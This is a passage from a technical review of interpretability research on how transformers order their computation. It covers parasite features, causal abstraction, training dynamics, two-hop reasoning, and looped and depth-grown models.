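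Researchers therefore face what the paper calls the non-linear representation dilemma. If they use only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear form, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that the network never computes. The theorem shows only that a map exists, not that it works on inputs outside the data used to fit it, so researchers can detect the worst cases by testing maps on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the scores were low.

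### Parasite features

Causal tests that use linear maps can be unreliable too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a deliberately absurd algorithm. It chooses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, giving "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". No competent language model works like this, so a causal test should reject the algorithm.

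A causal test can make a feature appear to control an output that the model computes without it. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate $g$ for the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and another coordinate $n$ for the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". The model chooses the verb from $n$ and ignores $g$. The coordinates $g$ and $n - g$ describe the same state without losing information. For a sentence about a man, let $g = -1$ and $n = -1$, so that $n - g = 0$. If we copy $g = +1$ from a sentence about a woman and keep $n - g$ at 0, $n$ becomes +1 and the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because the new coordinates tie the two together. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

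A suitable linear map provably exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. The two directions need not be connected in the model's normal computation. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with an extra linear adjustment to two coordinates. This was enough to make gender control whether the verb was singular or plural in Pythia 1B. Another experiment tested for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. If a map has found the carry, copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry, but the more flexible map found one, most clearly at layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded that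 Llama adds by the school method and carries the 1 at that layer.

Further tests suggested otherwise. The researchers moved hidden states around the plane that the map had found and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a real feature, the one that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. Deleting the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Llama therefore does not appear to need the carry representation that the test found, although other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, and Llama may still represent a carry in a non-linear form.

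Parasite features are harder to detect than Makelov's illusions because the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. A swap can then produce a state that looks normal for the model, though not for the sentence being processed.

### What it means to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. On an early account, a physical system runs a computation if some mapping links the system's states to the computation's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is too easy to satisfy, since one can nearly always construct such a mapping. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also affect one another in the same way the parts of the computation do.

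Geiger, Harding and Icard make this requirement precise with causal abstraction. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if one can redescribe the system's variables with a reversible map and then group them so that interventions on the system and on the algorithm have matching effects. This match would then be all there is to running the algorithm, rather than just evidence that a network runs it.

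They accept that, with no limit on the maps, the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues makes implementation nearly universal. They still defend the definition because a match provides real control, since changing the variable produces the predicted result. But they distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An algorithm that fits only through a contrived map doesn't support this kind of prediction.

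One of their examples shows why implementation in this sense can't settle the order of the steps. They describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two separate parts and four inputs, each 0 or 1. One part computes whether $a = b$, but nothing uses the result. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The answer is true exactly when $a = b$ and $c = d$ are both true or both false, so the answer and whether $a = b$ together determine whether $c = d$. A reversible map can therefore redescribe the circuit as one that checks both pairs and then compares them, although the circuit never computes whether $c = d$ on the way to its answer. Changing $a = b$ in the redescribed version also requires replacing the function that produces the answer.

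Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit runs the step-by-step algorithm. That objection has some merit for questions about order, because the definition requires the redescription to preserve the effects of interventions but lets it include a step that the circuit never takes.

### What evidence of order would require

To show that one step feeds another, researchers need to link interventions at two depths. Take 2 + 3 + 4 again, and suppose someone replaces the first number with 7 at layer 3. If the network adds the first two numbers by layer 8, their sum should change there from 5 to 10, and the answer from 9 to 14. Two more swaps would test the connection:

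- Putting the original 5 back at layer 8, while leaving the early change in place, should return the answer to 9. If it doesn't, the first number also reaches the answer by a route that bypasses the sum.
- Copying the 10 from the altered run into a normal run at layer 8 should give 14 without any early change. If it doesn't, that part of the state is not what carries the effect.

Pîslar and colleagues examined each layer separately, so their results show which variables can be swapped at each depth, but not whether the later variables depend on the earlier ones. The J-space experiments on Claude came closer to showing this dependence by comparing the depths at which swapping an intermediate result and swapping the answer took effect.

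Researchers also need to test the map on numbers or names not used to fit it, and on an untrained copy of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on hierarchical equality. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high IIA in a wide network therefore means little until researchers know what the same search achieves on random weights. Similarly, a pattern across layers that is supposed to show an order should not appear in the untrained copy.

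*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that more than one algorithm can fit the same network, so researchers should test rival algorithms, including ones that take the same steps in other orders and one with no intermediate steps. They should choose inputs for which the algorithms predict different outputs. For example, if the base is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source is 6 + 1 + 3, the predicted output is 11 when the swapped value is the sum of the first two numbers, 6 when it is the sum of the last two, 12 when it is the sum of the first and third, and 10 when it is the complete sum. A partial sum that scores higher than these rivals at some layers and lower at others gives more evidence about order than one that scores well at every layer.

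These checks might still miss a parasite feature. The false carry in Llama worked on sums the researchers had kept out of training. It would probably also pass a linked pair of swaps, because changing it pushes the answer in the expected direction wherever the change comes from. The researchers could tell it was false because the model could add almost as well without it.

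## How training shapes the order of computation

Causal tests on a trained network can show that it takes one step before another, but not how it came to do so. The order may come from how the network learned instead of from the problem. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers too often study trained models without asking how they developed. One study they cite looked for the attention heads that contribute most to determining the meaning of an ambiguous word. These heads were in different layers in different training runs, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. In such cases, a head's layer depends partly on chance during training.

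### Strong patterns first

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest at that moment. This makes learning greedy, because the network first learns whatever reduces the error soonest, then learns everything else with that already in place. (The first-order argument for refinement applies similar reasoning to layers instead of training time.) The effect is easiest to calculate in a deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear functions.

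Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a weight $a$, the next multiplies the result by $b$, and the correct output is $s$ times the input. The error is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$. If both weights start at the same small value, gradient descent changes their product $u = ab$ at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

While $u$ is tiny, the rate is tiny too, so almost nothing happens at first. Growth then accelerates and levels off as $u$ approaches $s$. Starting from $u_0$, the product reaches half its final value at time

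$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

Suppose the network learns two unrelated patterns with strengths of 3 and 1, both starting from 0.001. The stronger pattern reaches half its final strength at time 1.33, when the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its own. The weaker pattern reaches half its final strength at time 3.45. In a single-layer network, both patterns would reach half strength at time 0.69, so there would be no such stages.

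Larger deep linear networks also learn roughly one pattern at a time if their weights start small and the patterns don't overlap. Researchers call this greedy low-rank learning because each new pattern adds one to the rank of the matrix that the network computes. But these stages occur during training, not within a forward pass. Both layers take part in learning each pattern, and the patterns don't depend on each other.

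Practical networks also tend to learn simple patterns first. In studies that Biderman and colleagues review, language models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) tracked features in language models during training and found that most began to form around a particular point, and that more complex ones emerged later.

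Sometimes a later ability depends on an earlier one. In another study that Biderman and colleagues describe, a language model suddenly developed an internal structure that reflected grammar, and soon afterwards its grammatical abilities improved sharply. The researchers then changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it had caused the improvement.

### Which layers learn first

A theory of grokking connects the order of learning with the order of the layers. Grokking occurs when a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones, then learns to handle new ones after much more training. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analysed a network with one hidden layer and an output layer with weights $V$. Apart from a step that centres the data, the error signal that reaches the hidden layer is

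$$G = (Y-\hat{Y})V^{\mathsf T}$$

where $Y$ holds the correct answers and $\hat{Y}$ the network's answers. At first $V$ is random, so the signal is mostly noise and the hidden layer barely changes. The output layer learns first. It fits the training examples using the random features that the hidden layer happens to provide, which amounts to memorising them.

As $V$ improves, the signal begins to carry information about the correct answers. But once the fit is perfect, $Y - \hat{Y}$ is zero and the signal stops. Weight decay, a common training setting that constantly shrinks the weights, prevents a perfect fit. This leaves a small signal from which the hidden layer can slowly learn features that also work on new examples.

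Tian tested the theory on addition modulo 71, in which sums start again from 0 after 70. The network trained on 2,016 of the 5,041 possible sums. Its output weights changed substantially before its hidden weights did. The network grokked with a little weight decay, but not without any.

In a deeper network, Tian argues, the output layer again learns first, followed by the lowest layer. The lowest layer learns before the other hidden layers because it receives the actual input, while they receive the output of layers that are still random. Once it has learned useful features, the next layer can build on them, and so on upwards, so the hidden layers would learn in the order in which they run. But the output layer learns first and runs last, so the order of learning need not match the order of computation.

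The theorems cover only the two-layer network. The argument for deeper networks assumes that each layer receives only the output of the layer below. But a transformer's residual stream carries the original input to every layer, so a higher layer might not have to wait for those below it.

### Structures left over from training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks some structures in a finished network may no longer do anything. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares them to the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. Other structures may be side effects of training that never had a function. Early in training, a language model behaves like a simple table of word sequences, so traces of that stage could survive in a model that works quite differently.

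In image classifiers, for example, many neurons respond mainly to one class of image, such as cats, but a trained network may not depend on them to recognise that class. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed such neurons in a 50-layer residual network. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell over the next few passes without disappearing. Removing the selective neurons did more damage at the start of training than later. In the finished network, it did less damage than removing random neurons.

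Ranadive and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. When the penalty applied from the beginning, final accuracy was significantly lower, but when it started after five passes, accuracy hardly changed. Selective neurons therefore seem to help the network learn early in training but become mostly unnecessary later. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that preventing such neurons from developing improves performance. Earlier experiments on smaller networks had sometimes found this, but Ranadive and colleagues found the opposite when they suppressed selectivity from the start.

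Ranadive and colleagues also found that early and late layers represented images similarly at the start of training and much less similarly later. They suggest that all the layers first learn the same crude solution together, with the late layers relying on features from the early ones. The residual connections may explain why this differs from the layer-by-layer learning that Tian describes.

Structures left over from earlier in training could mislead researchers about the order of computation. If a network once used an intermediate value at layer 10 and later learned a better way to compute the answer, a probe might still find the value there, although replacing it should no longer change the answer. Saphra considers causal tests like this replacement necessary but not always sufficient, because disabling a neuron that interacts strongly with the rest of the network may harm performance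 for reasons unrelated to the neuron's supposed function. She recommends also checking whether a structure and the ability it is meant to explain appear at the same time in training.

### How a transformer learns two hops

Two-hop questions allow this kind of check, because researchers can invent all the facts and follow each lookup as it develops. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The model saw every fact on its own, as in "Barack's wife is Michelle". Most of the facts (95%) were also combined in many two-hop questions, such as what year Barack's wife was born. The other 5% never appeared in a two-hop question.

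After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of the training questions correctly but scored at most 9.2% on new combinations of the 95%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered the new combinations almost perfectly. It still could not combine the remaining 5% after two million steps.

Wang, Yue and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to compare the model at different points in training. In the finished model, the layers up to layer 5 look up the bridge entity and store it at the position of the first relation, here "wife". Layers 6 to 8 combine it with the second relation to find the answer. When grokking began, the bridge entity was already easy to read at layer 5, but changing that state had little effect on the answer. The effect grew as the model began to answer new questions, so the second hop seems to have formed later than the first. Until then,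 the model had probably memorised a direct link from each question to its answer.

The researchers attribute the change to how much each method has to store. One of their data sets had 273,600 two-hop questions, 7.2 for every fact in the 95%. A model that memorises everything must store these as well as the 40,000 facts, 313,600 items in all. A model that works in two hops needs the facts in its lower layers and, in its upper layers, a second copy of those it uses for second hops, at most 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the method that stores less, and increasing it made grokking faster, as did a larger share of two-hop questions. With 18 such questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

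This also explains why the model can't combine the remaining 5% of facts. Training never rewards it for storing a second copy of those facts in the upper layers. The same design did handle facts it had never seen used in a comparison when the task was to compare two entities' ages or other attributes. Neither lookup in that task depends on the other, so the model does both in the lower layers and compares the results in the upper layers. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact.

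### Practice in the right position

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested the two hops separately. The model first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of facts it had practised combining. Much later, it could also answer questions whose first fact it had only seen on its own, as long as it had practised combining the second. It never learned to answer questions where it had practised combining the first fact but had only seen the second on its own.

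The researchers then removed certain facts from the second position in all the training questions but left them in the first. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second position, but it did no worse on other questions. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) also found that a model answering without written reasoning could use a fact in a given position only if that fact had appeared there in training.

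Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge entity long before the model could reason with it. During the memorising stage, when the model could not yet answer new questions, they could decode it from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases for practised facts. So a network may contain a state that looks like the first step of a two-step calculation before it has learned to do the second.

### Passing on an answer instead of looking it up

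*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* examines why the second hop fails. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on the same kind of data, with 7.2 two-hop questions for each fact that appeared in them. As in the earlier studies, the model had formed the bridge entity by layer 5 and did the second lookup in the layers above.

The researchers first checked whether the model's representation of the bridge entity was usable, since the model might represent Michelle differently depending on whether it had reached her through "Barack's wife" or some other description. They took the layer 5 state for an entity from a single-fact question and swapped it into a two-hop question that needed the same entity. Early in training, the swap usually prevented the model from answering correctly. Later, it worked increasingly often, first for practised facts and then for facts the model had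 seen only on their own. Each improvement coincided with a rise in accuracy on the corresponding two-hop questions. By the end of training, the model had a common format for each entity, so the first hop couldn't explain the remaining failures.

Training on single facts teaches the upper layers to convert an answer into the right format, but not to look one up. When the model reads "Michelle, born in", the lower layers retrieve 1964 at the last token, and layers 6 to 8 only pass it on to the output. In a two-hop question, these upper layers receive Michelle instead of 1964, so they must retrieve the year. They can do this only for facts that appeared as second hops in training.

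Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, a linear map predicted the final state from the state at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, as one would expect if little computation remained, but much less well for two-hop questions. The second experiment blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. On single facts, preventing the relation from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. On two-hop questions, preventing the second relation from attending to the first in those layers cut accuracy to nearly zero, while blocking it in lower layers had almost no effect.

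Zhang and colleagues then trained only layers 6 to 8 on the unpractised facts. They gave these layers the internal states for an entity and a relation instead of the words, and the training included no two-hop questions about those facts. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed. The model had needed training in looking up those facts from internal states, but it didn't need examples that combined them.

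### Sharing the lower and upper layers

A simpler fix is to give the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that layer 5 is identical to layer 1, layer 6 to layer 2, and so on. The upper layers then also have whatever the lower layers learn about Michelle's birth. Back-patching did something similar on individual questions by sending a hidden state from a late layer through the lower layers again.

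For this to work, the bridge entity must enter layer 5 in a format that the shared weights can process. Zhang and colleagues compared its state at layer 5 with its state at layer 1 when the same entity is given as a token. The cosine similarity was about 0 in the ordinary model, meaning the two states were unrelated, and 0.81 in the model with shared weights. The table compares accuracy on new two-hop questions.

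| Facts that training never combined with others | Ordinary model | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
| First hop only | Over 80% | 97% |
| Second hop only | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Both | Almost 0% | 84% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives lower figures for the shared model: 80% when only the first fact was unpractised and 60% when both were. On ordinary-language questions built from the Wikidata database, a shared model scored 79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were. To get enough two-hop questions, the researchers chose a part of the database with unusually many connections. They cite another real-world question set that has only about 0.5 two-hop questions per fact, which is too few for this kind of learning.

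Wang, Yue and colleagues had already found that sharing weights helped, though the model learned to use unpractised facts much more slowly than practised ones. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to already-grokked models with shared weights. The models could often use a new fact as the first hop straight away. When they needed one as the second hop, they found the bridge entity but not the answer. Sharing weights makes a second lookup possible, but apparently doesn't guarantee it will work for every fact the model learns later.

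In the same study, He and colleagues found that changing the training questions can change how a model reaches its answer. When they added questions that used the unpractised facts in both positions, the model answered new questions by way of the bridge entity. When they added only questions with those facts in the second position, accuracy still rose late in training, as in grokking, but they did not find the correct bridge entity in the middle layers using the logit lens. These models were also worse at combining new facts with old ones. High accuracy on new questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to take the intermediate step.

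### Putting facts in the right layers

Large language models might fail at two-hop questions because they store the second fact in lower layers than the first, so the first hop finishes too late. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread randomly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order. If order were the only problem, a model should therefore get roughly half the questions right.

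In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, training also included a question that combined the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, answered both with and without written reasoning. For another 243 pairs, the models saw only the separate facts. They learned these facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the intermediate step, but they scored no better than chance when they didn't.

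The researchers then forced Llama to store the facts in the right order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, such as Russ's marriage, and only layers 12 to 24 on the second ones, such as Hay's birthplace. They then trained the whole model on two-hop questions and repeated all three stages. On new two-hop questions, the model's loss, which measures how little probability it gave to the right answer, fell slightly but remained close to chance. Having the facts in the right layers was therefore not enough, although the test was imperfect because the training also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at combining them in writing.

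The bridge entity may also have been in the wrong form. In training, "Hay" was the output of one fact and the input to another, and Balesni and colleagues suspect the model represents it differently in each role. The near-zero similarity Zhang and colleagues measured in their ordinary model fits this explanation. Balesni and colleagues also tried training Llama to represent the bridge entity at layer 10. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so they could not test whether a correct bridge entity would have been enough.

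Llama did better when only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught it, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked who created that person's favourite language. Averaged over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, although it could recall only about 65% of the real second facts. It couldn't have memorised these answers, because the people did not exist. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference. The results from the small transformers suggest that ordinary text may already have given Llama practice at looking up Scala's creator from an indirect description. Llama also answered some questions about two invented facts correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

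*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) supports this possibility by varying a model's pretraining data. When the data included text combining two facts about some people, the model correctly answered 54% of two-hop test questions about that group. It correctly answered only 1% about people whose facts had never appeared together, although it could recall 75% of their single facts.

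### A learned order can still be the working order

Training determines which facts a model can look up in its upper layers, so the order of its two hops is partly a product of its training history. The order is still real. In Zhang and colleagues' model, blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 destroyed the answers to two-hop questions, which means the second lookup happened there. Training history also explains the class-selective neurons in image classifiers, but removing them from a finished network does little harm. How a structure arose therefore doesn't show whether the network still uses it, and Saphra agrees that causal claims require interventions.

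A model's training history helps to show how far a result extends. Someone who tested Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model only on practised facts would find that it performed two-step reasoning almost perfectly, with the first hop in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. The causal tests would be correct, but the model would still fail whenever the second hop needed a fact that had appeared only on its own in training, even though it could recall that fact perfectly when asked directly.

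## What changes when layers are run repeatedly

In the two-hop experiments, the upper layers could not use facts stored only in the lower ones. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, removes this restriction by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the order of computation comes from the architecture, looping should change that order.

### One block, several passes

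Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use the simplest design. A block $f$ of $L$ layers processes the hidden states $h$ at all positions, and its output becomes its own next input:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f(h^{(r)}), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1$$

After $R$ passes, the model converts the final state into scores for the next token. A four-layer block that runs eight times does as much work in sequence as 32 ordinary layers but stores the weights of only four. Users can also increase $R$ after training.

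When a model runs the same block of four layers eight times, a layer number no longer identifies a single point in the computation. Layer 3 runs on a different input each time, and could look up the first fact of a chain in one pass and the second fact in the next. Researchers therefore count each run of a layer as a separate virtual layer, so the second run of layer 3 is virtual layer 7.

Designs also differ in what reaches the next pass. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers four times. After the first pass, the prompt survives only in the hidden states. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token after every pass. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, repeats only a core of four layers. Two layers before the core and two after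 it run once. The core receives the encoded prompt again on every pass, and the developers computed the training loss only on the final output.

In Ouro, both ways of counting layers matter. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared the matrices that the J-lens uses to relate each virtual layer to a later state. The matrices for two runs of the same layer were no more alike than those for any two virtual layers when the later state was the model's final output. They were much more alike when it was the end of each run's own pass, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 compared with 0.56 for random pairs. A layer therefore does much the same job in each pass, but its effect on the answer depends on which pass it runs in.

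### Small models that follow a chain

The most direct comparison of looped and ordinary transformers comes from Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) in *Inside the Loop*. They trained a looped model, which runs a four-layer block eight times, and an ordinary 32-layer transformer on the same task. Each prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 items in shuffled order, and the model must name the item a given number of links after a starting item. At the first training speed they tried, the looped model learned the task in all five runs and the ordinary one in none. At a slower speed, the ordinary model learned it in four of five runs.

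On problems with four links, probes of the looped model detected the successive items a few virtual layers apart, and the answer by layer 16. In the ordinary model, probes detected only the starting item in the first 25 layers, then all three intermediate items and the answer between layers 26 and 30. Patching confirmed that the looped model used its intermediate items.

This pattern can also appear without shared weights. When the researchers also trained the ordinary model to predict tokens from layers 8, 16 and 24, its intermediate items spread out over the layers too, though less evenly. The looped model also had different starting weights and a marker for each pass, so shared weights may not explain the whole difference between the two models.

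Looping can also change the algorithm a network learns. Li and colleagues found that ordinary transformers track rearranged objects by joining neighbouring stretches of the input. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, found that looped transformers instead work through such a list from beginning to end, solving a fixed number of positions in each pass. For lists of $n$ rearrangements and $T$ passes in training, this number is roughly

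$$v \approx \frac{n}{T}$$

With four objects, models that had one pass per rearrangement solved one position per pass. Models with one pass for every four rearrangements solved four positions per pass, and models with two passes per rearrangement took two passes to solve each position. The architecture favours working in sequence, but the number of passes used in training determines how much of the problem each pass covers.

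Extra passes improved accuracy until the model had finished computing, then reduced it. In one group of models trained with few passes, accuracy on lists of 32 rearrangements rose from 69% with eight passes to 97% with 16, then fell to 78% with 48.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also identify a weakness in tests that skip a pass. Once a looped model's state stops changing, another pass does nothing, so skipping one is harmless whatever the earlier passes did. In 50 of their models, skipping a single pass never spoiled a correct answer, although some of these models handled longer inputs far better than others. So if a model still answers correctly after a skipped pass, that is poor evidence that the loop only refines a guess.

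These tasks put all the necessary information in the prompt, but Kohli and colleagues trained looped models to chain facts stored in their weights. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined one such model, with four layers and six passes, on ten-hop questions. The bridge entities became decodable in the order of the chain. The researchers then replaced the part of the hidden state that identified the current entity with the corresponding part from another chain. One pass later, probes found the next two entities of the other chain in 81% to 98% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%, so a single pass can evidently cover more than one hop.

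When the researchers made this swap in the second pass or later, the model gave the other chain's answer in 79% to 97% of cases. In a control, they took the replacement from a question that reached the same entity by different relations, and the answer stayed the same more than 99.5% of the time. The later passes therefore depend on which entity the model has reached, and hardly at all on the relations that led to it. This is strong evidence that the model works in successive steps, though the model was small and had been trained on chains for a long time.

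Massoli and colleagues taught other looped models single facts about invented people, which required no chaining, and found that the facts could still appear gradually. When training scored only the last pass, the facts became readable over several passes, and later in models that stored more of them. When training scored every pass, the facts were almost fully readable after the first pass in all eight configurations. A fact that appears late may therefore reflect how the model was trained rather than an extra step of reasoning. Early appearance also doesn't guarantee that later passes can use the result. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped model whose bridge entity is decodable after the first pass, but not in the form the second pass requires.

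### What researchers have read from Huginn and Ouro

Early results from Huginn, a general language model, gave little sign of separate steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and checked whether the 6 appeared before the 7. In 67 problems it answered correctly, the intermediate and final results both became likelier over the first few of 16 passes, but the final result was likelier than the intermediate one. In most cases, the intermediate result became the likelier of the two around the sixth pass. The researchers suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but they did not test this.

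The readings also depended heavily on the tool. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships", while a readout through the model's own closing layers gave digits. After the first layer, the results were reversed. Huginn was also a poor subject for this test because it solved only 19% of such problems. More passes did not help it much with the word problems in GSM8K either. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, whereas with written reasoning it reached at least 24.9%.

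Wang and Reid found clearer steps by fitting a separate J-lens for each pass. They asked Ouro 2.6B about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first pass, the readouts were words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second pass and remained in the third and fourth. When they asked an easier question, about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was already the top prediction at the end of the first pass.

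Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro turns its state into something close to a prediction at the end of each pass, then works out the concept "Italy" again in the next pass rather than simply keeping it. In Huginn, an answer such as "Tokyo" stayed readable from the second or third pass to the sixteenth, but only because the core kept receiving the prompt. When the researchers replaced the encoded prompt with one that differed by a word, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those with the change at the twelfth pass. If the 16 passes had carried out a long sequence of steps, such a late change should have left too few passes to repeat them.

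The best evidence that a later pass adds a step comes from *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026). Its prompts state who has which box and what colour each box contains, then ask a question. After one pass, Ouro answered nearly all the single-lookup questions correctly. On two-hop questions, such as which colour is in Bob's box, the 1.4-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 58% after the first pass to 94% after the third, and the 2.6-billion version's rose from 65% to 99.5%.

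Attention finds information by comparing a query computed at the current position with keys computed at earlier positions. Mu and Wang took the queries at the last position from the third pass and inserted them into the first. Of the errors that the third pass would have corrected, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about as many as guessing would.

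They also inserted queries from a prompt in which Bob had another box. The models then most often gave the colour that the current prompt assigned to that other box (45% and 48% of cases), and seldom the colour from the other prompt (13% and 8%). The later queries seem to specify which box to look in, which is the information a second hop needs. But about a third of the larger model's answers followed the position of a line in the prompt. On natural questions, the repair was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

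On ordinary text, most of what the passes do looks more like refinement. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models. In six of them, including the four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answers already had their final prediction after the first pass. Huginn's predictions settled more gradually, with 33% final after one pass and 90% only after eight to 11. The leading prediction switched about as often on harder mathematics problems as on easier ones. But these averages, like depth scores, could easily hide a step such as the one from boot to Italy.

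A model's computation can continue after its prediction has settled. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, found that intermediate answers in Huginn and Ouro can match the final answer while their scores are still changing.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to combine these results. In most of the looped models studied, each pass resembles a run through an entire ordinary network, with the same stages in the same order, so one pass could complete a lookup and prepare its result for the next. Current evidence suggests that Ouro can use its second or third pass for another step when a question requires one, but that on most tokens the later passes refine or rebuild what the first pass produced. There is still little evidence that Huginn performs successive steps.

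### Models that grow deeper during training

A looped model uses the same weights in every pass, while a depth-grown model copies layers only to initialize new ones, which then learn separately. In MIDAS, training begins with a few layers, four in this case. At intervals, the trainers copy a block of four layers from the middle of the network and insert the copy next to the original. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (December 2025) introduced a variant, LIDAS, that copies the layers around the exact midpoint.

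The finished network has the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start, so the comparison isolates the effect of training history. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the versions grown with MIDAS and LIDAS both had higher depth scores than the ordinary model, suggesting that they computed more in their higher layers. On a task of tracking the values of variables, readouts from the ordinary model were nearly as accurate at layer 18 as at the end, while readouts from the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Accuracy on mathematical word problems was 13.8% for the ordinary model, 16.1% with MIDAS and 18.6% with LIDAS, but scores for factual knowledge hardly differed.

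So the architecture of ordinary language models doesn't make a weak upper half inevitable. But greater use of the upper layers doesn't mean they carry out later reasoning steps. The grown models also tolerated swaps of whole groups of layers better than the ordinary model did, which would be odd if each group handled a particular step. The researchers found that the layers within a block have distinct roles, and these roles repeat from block to block, much as they do from pass to pass in a looped model.

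### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare such different designs, since a layer can contain many operations that depend on one another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform without producing anything a person can read. They treat a network as a circuit in which each operation either combines two numbers, as addition does, or applies a function to one. The depth of a network $f$ is then

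$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, and $P$ is a path through it. The formula takes the longest path in each circuit, because operations on separate paths can run at the same time. It then takes the circuit whose longest path is shortest, so a wasteful design doesn't count as deep.

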